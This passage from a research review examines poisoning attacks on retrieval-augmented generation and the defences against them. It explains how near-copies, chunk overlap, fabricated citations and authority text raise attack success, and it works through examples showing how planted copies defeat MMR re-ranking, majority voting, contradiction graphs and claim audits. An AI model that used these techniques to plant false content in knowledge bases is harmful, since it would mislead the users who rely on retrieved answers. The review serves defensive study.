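- chunks of 512 or 768 tokens, overlapping by 64 or 100 tokens;
- two language models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b.

For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style paragraph that opened with the question and a false answer. A regression then estimated the average effect of each setting on the results, compared with a baseline of BM25, HotpotQA, a k of two, one database and Llama 4 Scout.

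The graph retriever lowered the chance that any poisoned passage appeared in the results by 17 percentage points and lowered attack success by 14 points. BGE lowered them by 4 and 7 points. The choice of language model affected attack success even more. Using gpt-oss-120b raised it by 17 points, partly because that model declined to answer less often.

The advantage over BM25 may be specific to this attack, because the planted paragraphs repeated key terms from the question, which BM25 counts. In Sung and colleagues' tests on NFCorpus, the dense retriever BGE-small did worse than BM25, with planted documents reaching the top ten for 98.8% of questions, compared with 87.6% under BM25. Pereira and colleagues also found that the dense and graph retrievers helped much more on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, where poison remained common in the results whichever retriever they used.

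Retrieving five chunks instead of two raised the chance of retrieving any poison by 9 points. This is consistent with the earlier table, where a larger k reduces the poisoned share, because the two measure different things. A larger k makes a single planted passage more likely to be retrieved, but its greatest possible share of the results falls from a half to a fifth. If five planted passages already fill the top five, retrieving more can only add clean text, as *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) points out. So the best k depends on how many copies the defender expects. Pereira and colleagues did not report the poisoned share, but they found that attack success often rose with k when the retriever was weak.

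Their database results come closest to a test of copying. The second database held the same documents as the first, with or without the poison. Adding a clean second database lowered attack success by 4.4 points, raised the rate of correct answers by 6.0 points and moved the highest-ranked poisoned passage down 1.7 places. Poisoning the second database as well raised attack success by 6.2 points, lowered the rate of correct answers by 6.6 points and moved the top poisoned passage back up 1.6 places.

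Pereira and colleagues conclude that replicating poison across databases amplifies its influence. This holds when two poisoned databases are compared with one clean and one poisoned. Compared with a single poisoned database, however, attack success rises by only 1.8 points and correct answers fall by 0.6, changes small enough to be noise. Copying the whole database doubles the clean passages along with the poisoned ones, so their ratio stays the same. An organisation that mirrors its documents therefore gains some protection only if the mirror stays clean.

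*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a more targeted version of this defence, in which the defender adds texts that correctly answer each attacked question. To use it, the defender has to know which questions the attacker has chosen.

### Overlapping chunks

An attacker can also get near-copies without writing them. Many systems overlap neighbouring chunks so that a sentence at a boundary keeps its context, and the overlapping text appears in both chunks. With 512-token chunks, about 14% of a long document's text appears in two chunks if the overlap is 64 tokens, and about 24% if it is 100 tokens.

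Overlap also splits a page into more chunks. A page of 2,000 tokens makes four chunks of up to 512 tokens with no overlap, five with an overlap of 64 and seven with an overlap of 256. If the page restates its false claim throughout, each chunk can take a place in the results. Long clean pages gain extra chunks in the same way, so overlap helps the planted page only when it is long and the clean pages competing with it are short or few.

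Pereira and colleagues found no consistent difference between overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens on any of their measures. But the planted texts were single paragraphs, which would normally fit inside one chunk, so overlap wouldn't duplicate them. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how overlap affects long planted pages.

### Re-ranking for diversity

If copies win places by resembling one another, the obvious remedy is to penalise resemblance. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, does this by choosing passages one at a time from a longer list of candidates. At each step it picks the candidate d with the highest value of

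λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s),

where q is the question and the maximum is taken over the passages s already chosen. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the rule is ordinary ranking by relevance, and lower values penalise redundancy more.

Take a set of near-copies with a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.95 to one another. The best clean passage has a similarity of 0.70 to the question and 0.50 to the copies. At the first step nothing has been chosen, so there is no penalty and a copy wins on relevance. At the second step the remaining copies and the clean passage have these values:

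| λ | Another copy | Clean passage | Chosen second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.075 | 0.100 | Clean passage |
| 0.7 | 0.275 | 0.340 | Clean passage |
| 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.580 | Another copy |

The clean passage is chosen over a copy when λ is below about 0.82. Below that value, the penalty for the copies' extra redundancy, 0.45 × (1 − λ), is greater than the benefit of their extra relevance, 0.10 × λ. If the planted texts were worded more differently, with a similarity of only 0.70 to one another, the cut-off would fall to about 0.67.

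The third place is harder to protect. Suppose the next clean passage has a similarity of only 0.50, both to the question and to the passages already chosen. At a λ of 0.7 its value is 0.20, below the 0.275 of another copy, so the copy takes the third place. The penalty depends only on the most similar passage already chosen, so it does not grow as copies accumulate. Each further copy is also worth 0.275 and beats the same clean passage, until the copies or the places run out. With five places, MMR in this example would replace one copy out of five.

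At a λ of 0.5, the weak clean passage would take third place, but the model would then read a passage that has little to do with the question. Flooding works best on questions for which the store has few good clean passages, and MMR cannot supply the missing ones.

Two studies from 2026 tested MMR against planted text. Sung and colleagues applied it with a λ of 0.7 to 50 candidates. The share of questions with any planted document in the top ten stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. This measure could hardly have shown an improvement, because it counts a result with one copy the same as a result with five. nDCG is more informative. MMR raised it on SciFact from 0.183 to 0.234, about the level that the search had reached with three planted documents instead of five, but on NFCorpus only from 0.160 to 0.164.

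In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted documents that were accurate but argued only one side of a controversial issue. For each of 210 questions, they used MMR with a λ of 0.5 to choose five documents from the top 20. MMR reduced the average number of planted documents among the five from 1.74 to 1.05 when the planted documents argued in favour, and from 1.42 to 0.90 when they argued against. It also roughly halved the slant of the model's answers.

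Much of that reduction came from looking further down the ranking. Choosing five of the 20 at random brought the averages down to 1.27 and 1.15. The planted documents also made varied arguments, so they were not near-copies. MMR might do better against more similar texts. Neither study tried MMR on near-copies of a false claim and then checked the model's answers.

MMR can also make ordinary searches worse. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently lowered nDCG in single-field collections. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) cites evaluations in which MMR did no better than plain similarity search, and notes that passages chosen for being different may be related to the question without answering it. However, *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a system in which MMR and a similar method improved answer accuracy.

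The re-ranker *GRADA* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) also compares documents with one another, but it does nearly the opposite of MMR. It promotes documents that resemble many others in the results and demotes isolated ones. Yang and colleagues report that this cut attack success by at least 30%. The approach makes sense against a planted text that resembles the question more than it resembles the other documents. But once near-copies outnumber the clean passages, rewarding resemblance could favour the copies.

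Even when MMR removes every copy but one, that copy usually keeps first place, and one can be enough to change the model's answer. Korn (2026, *Architecture Matters*) gave the model ten passages and planted a single document per question, which dismissed sources for the correct answer as outdated. A standard RAG system using GPT-5-mini then gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without the poison. *DenialRAG* (2026) found similar rates, between 87% and 93%, with one poisoned passage and Mistral-7B, and adding clean passages did not lower them.

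## Does a model believe a claim more because it is repeated?

In some tests it does. When a language model has to choose between two conflicting facts and has no other way to check them, it tends to pick the one that appears twice, even if both copies come from the same source. When a model rates how true a claim is, the effect of repetition ranges from large to none, depending on the model. "Believe" is shorthand here for giving an answer a higher probability or a claim a higher rating.

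Korn's tests showed that a single poisoned passage can change an answer. Once extra copies reach the model, they could add to this effect in two ways. The model may follow them because several sources seem to agree, which is reasonable if each source established the fact separately. It may also favour words simply because they occur more often in its input. Near-copies can have both effects, because they look like a majority and repeat the same text.

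### One source, shown twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated these effects. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair about an invented entity such as a person, building or organisation. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Because the entities were fictional, the right value could not have come from the model's training data.

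Each table could also name an invented source: a government office, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The team recorded the probability of each answer without sources and then with them. Their measure of source preference is the difference,

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources),

averaged over all pairs, where A is the answer that the source in question supports. They ran every pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position. All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without, and 11 of them preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Government offices ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers.

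The team then set one government table against a social media claim and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The last column shows the average change in source preference, in percentage points, from a baseline of one table on each side.

| Social media side | Copies of the table | Sources named | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, repeated | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |
| Two users, a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
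| Two users, one shared table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |

Showing one user's table twice changed the answers almost as much as showing matching tables from two users, with a difference of only about 4 points. In both cases, all 13 models came to prefer the social media answer over the government's. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government's answer. Most of the apparent majority effect therefore came from repeated text.

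The shared table may understate the effect of a real majority, since the second source was only a name in the table's heading. But the models did use those headings, since naming a source had already been enough to change their answers.

The models also mostly preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with one, and repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source. How easily repetition reverses a preference depends partly on how strong the preference was. For example, Gemma-3-4B originally favoured the government over social media by only 3.4 points, and repetition shifted its answers by 33.2 points.

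### Warnings and training

A warning in the prompt moved the models' answers back towards the government source, but in most cases it did not restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each answer, judge their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This worked better against one repeated user than against two users with a table each, and it did restore the original preferences of the largest Llama model. A prompt that mentioned only credibility had a similar but slightly weaker effect.

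Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Cordon-MAS* when they told a model to look for contradictions between retrieved documents and ignore suspicious ones. The attack success rate fell from 34% to 24%. In the attacks that still succeeded, the model could note a contradiction in its written reasoning and yet endorse the false claim.

Training had a larger effect in Gemma-3-4B, the only model Schuster and colleagues tried it on. They trained a copy of the model to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. Together with the credibility prompt, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2. The improvement carried over to government and social media sources, even though the training examples used only newspapers and private persons as sources.

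These results come from models from 2025 or earlier, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. A larger or newer model that reasons about its sources might respond differently.

### The illusory truth effect

People show a similar bias. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that students rated statements as more valid when they had seen them before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

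In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 and 1,000 people would rate a statement as more true if they had seen it before, using the same 100 statements for both. In the first round, participants rated statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance. In the second, they rated a mixture of old and new statements. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, having seen it before raised the truth rating by 0.54 in GPT-3 and 0.26 in people. Ratings for the other three qualities did not rise.

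The effect disappeared in both groups when participants had already rated the statement's truth in the first round. GPT-3's second prompt included its earlier ratings, so it may have just copied them.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models in a simulated news feed. Each model played a social media user and reacted to five feeds of four posts. One claim appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The team collected 336,000 ratings across 100 statements and many feeds. The table gives the average difference in rating between repeated and new claims.

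| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues found a different pattern in each model. Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, which fits the illusory truth effect. It raised Qwen's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, which looks more like a general effect of familiarity. Llama rated repeated claims slightly truer but lower on the other ratings, and GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth. The difference between Gemma and Qwen matters little for a RAG system, since both rated repeated claims about one point truer.

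In the three models where repetition affected truth ratings, it raised them most for claims that the model otherwise rated as less true. Ratings for such claims have more room to rise, but these are also the kind of claims an attacker would want to promote. Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, nearly the same share as differences between the statements themselves.

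The experiment compared five appearances with none, so it cannot show how much the second or fifth appearance added to the first. Schuster and colleagues compared two copies with one but did not test more, so neither study shows how the effect grows as an attacker adds copies.

### The model and the task

Both studies tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three preferred the repeated table when they had to choose, but repetition hardly changed Llama's truth ratings in the news feed. So a model can be susceptible to repetition in one task and barely affected by it in another.

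The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. When a model chooses between two equally plausible birthdays for an invented person, it has little to go on except the sources and the number of copies. The news feed contained no post planted to contradict the repeated claim, and many of the statements concerned real subjects that might have appeared in the model's training data. Models also differ in how they were trained, which Bouleimen and colleagues think affects susceptibility more than size or family does.

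A RAG system resembles both tasks because its passages may conflict, as the tables did, and the model may also know something about the subject. This evidence suggests that repetition matters most when the passages conflict and the model knows little about the subject, as can happen with a company's internal documents or recent news.

### Voting on separate answers

Some defences avoid showing the model all the passages together. RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer separately from each passage or group of passages and then combines the answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes this as majority voting on keywords or next-token probabilities. If each passage gets its own prompt, a second copy can't influence how the model reads the first, but each copy still gets a vote.

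Suppose a system retrieves five passages for the question of who runs OpenAI. Three are near-copies that name Tim Cook, and two are clean passages that name Sam Altman.

| What the system counts | Cook | Altman | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 3 | 2 | Cook |
| Sources, if the clean passages are independent | 1 | 2 | Altman |
| Sources, if both clean passages copy one press release | 1 | 1 | Tie |

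Suppose that Cook and Altman are the only possible answers, that they start out equally likely, and that any independent source is right 80% of the time. Each source then multiplies the odds on its answer by four. Three independent sources for Cook and two for Altman would make Cook four times as likely as Altman. But if the three Cook passages all come from one source, Altman is four times as likely as Cook.

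To count sources, the system has to identify which passages depend on one another. A filter that removes similar passages would reduce the three copies to one if their wording were close enough, but it might also remove one of two newspaper reports that used the same quotation, even if each newspaper had confirmed the story.

A majority vote can offer a guarantee only while fewer than half of the votes come from poisoned passages. Some retrieved passages don't answer the question, so there may be fewer votes than passages. Yu and colleagues tested RobustRAG with one planted document per question and ten documents retrieved. On SciFact the attack still succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 62% without a defence, perhaps because few of the other nine documents addressed the claim. Across five collections, RobustRAG cut average attack success from 27.5% to 14.3%.

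### Contradiction graphs

ReliabilityRAG also starts by generating a separate answer from each passage. A second model then compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If that probability exceeds 50%, the system treats the two passages as contradictory. It then looks for the largest set of passages in which no two contradict each other and passes that set to the language model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

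In the OpenAI example, each of the three Cook passages contradicts both Altman passages. The three copies form the largest set without a contradiction, so the system would discard the clean Altman passages. If it merged the copies first, it would keep the two Altman passages. In a tie, the rule about rank could favour the attacker, because a passage that copies the question often ranks first.

Shen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes, the method keeps exactly the clean passages as long as fewer than half of all passages are poisoned. If the detector makes some mistakes and at most one fifth of the passages are poisoned, the chance of excluding every poisoned passage approaches certainty as the number of passages grows. Both guarantees assume that the clean passages are relevant and agree with one another.

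The guarantee holds even if the poisoned passages all agree, so near-copies break it only when there are too many of them. If an attacker gets five into the results, the system needs to retrieve at least 11 passages to meet the first limit and 25 to meet the second. Three copies among five retrieved passages would exceed both limits.

The second guarantee also needs a very accurate detector. With ten passages, two of them poisoned, the detector's rate of falsely reporting a contradiction between two clean answers must be below about 6%, and the limit gets stricter as the number of clean passages grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used classified about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores also include other kinds of error, but they give little assurance that the detector meets this limit.

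ReliabilityRAG did well when one passage in ten was poisoned. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, putting the poisoned passage first cut the accuracy of ordinary RAG from 66.6% to 31.2%, while ReliabilityRAG fell only from 66.0% to 59.6%. These attacks used hidden instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

For larger searches they use a version that repeatedly samples two passages, favouring high-ranked ones, and compares the resulting answers. It still performed reasonably well when the attacker controlled the 20 lowest-ranked of 50 passages, but under the weights in the main experiments those 20 would account for less than 4% of the draws. Near-copies tend to rank high. Five of them in the top five places would account for 41% of the draws, and about 65% of the sampled pairs would contain at least one.

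### Claims that recur across sources

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compare individual sentences instead of whole answers. Their defence treats each sentence as a claim and uses a language-inference model to find support and contradiction between claims from different passages. Each claim gets the score

log(1 + n) + α × trust + β × r,

where n is the number of claims that support it, trust is a rough rating of the website, and r is its search score. The weights α and β keep the last two terms secondary. The system removes claims that fit poorly with the rest. It then uses the remaining claims only if they contain few contradictions and come from enough different websites. Otherwise the language model answers without retrieved text.

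MIRAGE assumes that correct claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. Near-copies of a false passage make the false claim recur instead. In the five-passage example, each false sentence is supported by two others and each true one by at most one, so the first part of the score is 1.10 for the false claim and 0.69 for the true one. The website check would help if all three copies were on one site, but not if the attacker had used several. MIRAGE also searches separately for evidence against its leading claims, which could recover clean passages that the copies had pushed out of the results.

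In Eletter and colleagues' main tests, GPT-4o-mini introduced errors into each passage separately, so the false claims were unlikely to match. When half the passages were polluted, MIRAGE raised GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score from 53.9% to 83.4%. When all the passages were polluted, it raised the score from 39.9% to 78.0%, but the model scored 75.9% without retrieval. Most of that recovery therefore came from ignoring the passages. A test in which several passages repeated the same false claim would be harder.

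### When poisoned passages support each other

Yu and colleagues ran a test of that kind on their own defence, Cordon-MAS. It extracts claims from the retrieved documents, audits them, and lets the model that writes the answer see only the approved claims. The audit calculates a risk score,

R = I × (1 − S),

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of comparable claims from other documents that agree with it. The audit rejects a claim if R exceeds 0.65.

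Three near-copies among five passages can easily pass this check. Each copy agrees with two of the other four claims, so S is 0.5 and R cannot exceed 0.5 if I has a maximum of 1. Removing one copy would also change the answer very little, which lowers I. A clean claim agrees with only one of the other four, so S is 0.25 and the audit could reject it if its influence were high enough.

Cordon-MAS reduced average attack success to 2.1% against a single planted document, but it declined to answer about 40% of questions when there was no attack. When Yu and colleagues planted documents that supported one another, the attack got past the audit 70.3% of the time and past the whole system 63.3%. Checking claims against the model's own knowledge cut the success rate of such attacks on SciFact from 46.9% to 26.5%.

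Yu and colleagues conclude that once an attacker controls several retrieved documents that agree, a defence needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents. They suggest verified knowledge bases, or information about who published a document and with what authority. Checking the publisher's authority alone would not have stopped the Dark Sourcery scammers, who posted on government and university sites.

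## Do fabricated citations make false content more convincing to a model?

Fabricated citations can make false content more convincing to a model, but the effect depends on the model and the task, and the largest test found that they did not consistently make false claims more convincing. A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. An attacker who adds one to a poisoned chunk is relying on authority bias, the tendency to accept a claim because an expert, an institution or a publication appears to support it. Models show this bias in some experiments, but the evidence is stronger for plain statements that an institution has confirmed an answer than for academic-style references.

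### Planted and model-invented citations

Much of the research on fake references studies how language models invent them in their own answers, rather than whether they make false content more convincing to a model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes these invented references as having no basis in any source the model received. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models with access to real search results still invented 3% to 13% of the URLs they cited.

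A planted fake citation is already in the document when the model reads it. The model may repeat the citation accurately, so comparing the answer with the retrieved text would reveal no error.

Citations invented by models can also end up in a knowledge base. Ansari (2026), which the same paper discusses, classified 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A knowledge base that includes such papers contains fabricated citations that no attacker planted, so finding one does not prove poisoning.

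### Judging a single claim

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Each prompt pairs a claim with a citation that gives an author, a publication and a year. The claim is true or false and the citation is real or fabricated, which gives four combinations of about 55,000 prompts each. Every claim also appears without a citation, as a baseline. Three small models answered the full set, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000.

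A "real" citation here means only that the publication exists. The team took half of the citations from a different field than the claim. It had no suitable real references for general knowledge, so it borrowed them from the other three fields. Many of the real citations were therefore unsupporting citations, which name real works that do not say what they are cited for.

The measure is the hallucination rate, which is the share of responses, excluding refusals, that a separate model, Qwen3-8B, marked as hallucinated. Qwen3-8B read each response together with the correct label for the claim and the details of the source. When researchers checked 1,500 responses by hand, the agreement score (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance) was 0.83. A hallucination would normally mean denying a true claim or accepting a false one, but the yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish these errors from others,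 such as inventing details about the cited paper.

The four combinations changed the hallucination rate as follows, compared with the same kind of claim without a citation.

| Claim | Fabricated citation | Real citation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Up in all seven models, by 3.2 to 22.3 points | Up in six of the seven, by 2.8 to 15.6 points |
| False | Down in three models, by 6.5 to 13.9 points; up in three, by at most 4.6; no clear change in one | Broadly the same division between models |

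Fabricated citations on true claims had the largest effect, but an attacker spreading falsehoods needs them to work on false claims. The results for individual models help explain why the effect differed between true and false claims.

| Model | True claims, no citation | Change with a fabricated citation | False claims, no citation | Direction with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | +22.3 points | 39.9% | Down |
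| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | +19.6 points | 21.0% | Down |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | +15.0 points | 17.0% | Down |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | +10.2 points | 11.2% | Up |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | +3.8 points | 21.5% | Up |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | +3.7 points | 42.2% | Up |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | +3.2 points | 19.4% | No clear change |

With fabricated citations, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose on true claims but fell by 6.5 points on false ones. Llama and GPT 5.4 mini show the same pattern. If these errors are mostly denials of true claims and acceptances of false ones, the models were rejecting cited claims more often whether or not they were true, which is the opposite of authority bias. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation may prompt closer scrutiny of a false claim. General suspicion of cited claims fits both results better, because closer scrutiny should have reduced errors on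 true claims too.

The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, so citations seem to have made them worse at telling the two apart. Even for these models, errors on false claims increased only slightly.

Khurana and colleagues' main finding is that any citation increases hallucination in every model, but this result averages over true and false claims. For Claude Haiku, the average rise of about 4 points combines a 15.0-point rise for one type of claim with a 6.5-point fall for the other. They also state that true claims with fabricated citations had the highest hallucination rate in every model, but their figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24.1% of those prompts and on 42.2% of false claims with no citation.

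Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on false claims in an earlier test, reported in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*. They attributed false claims to sources that had not made them, choosing each source either at random or to match the subject. The table gives the resulting hallucination rates.

| Model | No citation | Random citation | Matched citation |
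|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

GPT-4.1 labelled these responses, and it was right only 75.2% of the time on a standard hallucination test. It could also mark a response as hallucinated because the citation looked implausible, even though its instructions were to judge the claim. That would inflate the increases and explain why random citations had more effect than matched ones in all three models, when a matched citation should be more convincing. AuthorityBench's false-claim result is probably more reliable, because its judge had the correct label for each claim. But the two tests have no model in common, so some of the disagreement may be real.

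### Journals, experts and legal claims

Khurana and colleagues sorted their fabricated citations into four tiers of prestige and found almost no difference in hallucination rates. The rates varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. If models deferred to authority, citations to famous journals should be more persuasive than citations to obscure ones. The format of the citation mattered more than prestige, with differences of 4 to 17 points.

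Rank does seem to matter when the authority is a person. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from mathematics, law and medicine, and added a line saying which answer someone endorsed. Without an endorsement, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. Most other models also did worse as the endorser's rank rose, though not at every step.

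These findings are compatible. "Board-certified physician" expresses rank in ordinary words, while a journal's name does so only if the model connects it with a reputation. The endorsement also points directly to one of the listed answers. Mammen and colleagues also took the answer from the model's probabilities for each option, without letting it write out any reasoning. This could make the reasoning models look more suggestible than they are in use.

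Legal claims were the most robust in AuthorityBench, with small and often statistically insignificant changes. Khurana and colleagues attribute this to the distinctive style of legal writing and to low initial error rates. The robustness held mainly when the citation was also from law. DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated on 7.0% of legal claims with citations from law and 35.7% with citations from other fields. The small effect of legal citations does not mean that the models noticed when a cited case was invented.

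The models performed worst on general knowledge, where Llama's hallucination rate on true claims with fabricated citations reached 77.9% and Claude Haiku's reached 77.4%. Many of these claims concern subjects such as popular culture, where a scholarly reference looks out of place, and this mismatch may have made the models less likely to accept the claims.

### Models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, to compare or grade other systems' answers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had three models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to 500 questions about common misconceptions. The incorrect answers came with fabricated citations, the names of institutions and scholarly jargon. The table gives the share of correct choices with an ordinary prompt, with a warning about authority bias, and after the judge reviewed its own decision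 for bias.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemma did about as well as random guessing. There are no figures for the same answers without citations, so the size of the drop is unknown. But the questions were not too hard for these judges, which chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time in a parallel test from the same question collection, where the wrong answers sounded confident and the right ones hesitant. It is harder to say how much of the damage the citations did, since institutional names and jargon appeared alongside them. Yin and colleagues also describe their general method as strengthening wrong answers while weakening right ones.

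Self-review corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that its original choice was unbiased. A model can therefore recognise a fake reference and still fail to discount it.

Older studies of model judges disagree about whether references help or hurt a response. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used invented book references to test for authority bias, and later work cited such bias as a weakness of judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tried to exploit this bias by adding references to a model's responses, but GPT-4o-mini gave those responses lower scores, often labeling the references "unnecessary". The responses answered open-ended requests, including some for programming help, and at least some of the references were real but irrelevant. In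 contrast, the citation in Yin and colleagues' test looked like evidence for the answer itself.

### Choosing between conflicting passages

A RAG system often has to answer from passages that disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web passages on each side. The model read one passage from each side and answered using only those two. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supports.

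The team then edited the passages that supported "yes" and compared the results with those of a harmless edit, a closing line that thanked the reader. Adding scientific references left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Edits that made a passage more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially. The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open-weight models of the same period, so newer ones may behave differently.

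*One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports that claimed authority has a large effect in a full RAG system. Its attack, AuthChain, plants one document per question. The document contains a chain of evidence that connects the facts in the question to the false answer, and authority text that presents an institution as endorsing the answer and gives recent dates. Because the authority text is not a list of references, the experiment measures the effect of false endorsements more than that of fabricated citations.

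The test used Contriever to retrieve five documents for each of PoisonedRAG's target questions, 100 from each of three collections. For comparison, the team also planted one document from PoisonedRAG and one from HijackRAG, an attack that includes an instruction to the model. The attack success rates below are averages over six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3.

| Planted document | HotpotQA: retrieved / attack success | MS-MARCO: retrieved / attack success | Natural Questions: retrieved / attack success |
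|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 100% / 59.5% | 93% / 44.8% | 97% / 56.2% |
| HijackRAG | 100% / 56.0% | 81% / 36.0% | 87% / 43.7% |
| Evidence chain alone | 99% / 72.5% | 89% / 56.7% | 93% / 61.8% |
| Authority text alone | 99% / 77.3% | 68% / 58.0% | 65% / 55.2% |
| Both parts (AuthChain) | 98% / 87.0% | 91% / 81.5% | 94% / 77.8% |

Adding authority text to the evidence chain raised attack success by 14 to 25 points and barely changed retrieval, so most of the gain must have come from the way the models used the document. This doesn't prove that authority caused the gain, because the combined document is likely to be longer and gives the false answer in both parts, and the study had no version with an equal amount of neutral text.

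A second experiment used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieval. The team replaced the right answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then tested the altered documents with and without authority text while increasing the share of correct documents. The attack success rates below are averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Share of correct documents | Plain false documents | With authority text |
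|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.2% | 60.9% |
| 67% | 12.8% | 45.3% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 45.3% |

A plain false document lost most of its influence once correct documents outnumbered it. A false document with authority text still changed nearly half of the answers when three quarters of the documents were correct. An attacker who can do this with one document has less need to add near-copies of it.

Two defences reduced AuthChain's success without stopping it. InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the retrieved documents support an answer, left average attack success at 39% to 46%, depending on the collection. AstuteRAG, which compares the documents with the model's own knowledge, left it at 29% to 41%. A single PoisonedRAG document succeeded only 8% to 16% of the time against AstuteRAG.

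AuthChain's result may differ from Wan and colleagues' because its added text addresses the question more directly. On a contested subject, a scientific reference shows that an argument has a source, but both sides usually have sources. A statement that an institution has confirmed a particular name or date settles a factual question, if the model accepts it. Such a statement also repeats the answer and much of the question's subject, which makes the document more relevant, and relevance raised win rates in Wan and colleagues' test. AuthChain's advantage could therefore be partly due to relevance. However, in Schuster and colleagues' tables, where the named source was the only addition, models favored government offices over social media users, which suggests that authority has some effect of its own.

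### When there is only one source

None of these studies gave a model a single retrieved passage and varied only whether it contained a fabricated citation. A fabricated citation may add little in that case, since PoisonedRAG's texts and Germain's hot-dog page succeeded without scholarly references.

A citation could do more to make a false passage convincing if the model already had some knowledge that contradicted the passage. AuthorityBench is the closest test of this, since its models had only their own knowledge to weigh against a false claim. In that test, fabricated citations sometimes made false claims more convincing and sometimes made them less so.

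### Citations and retrieval

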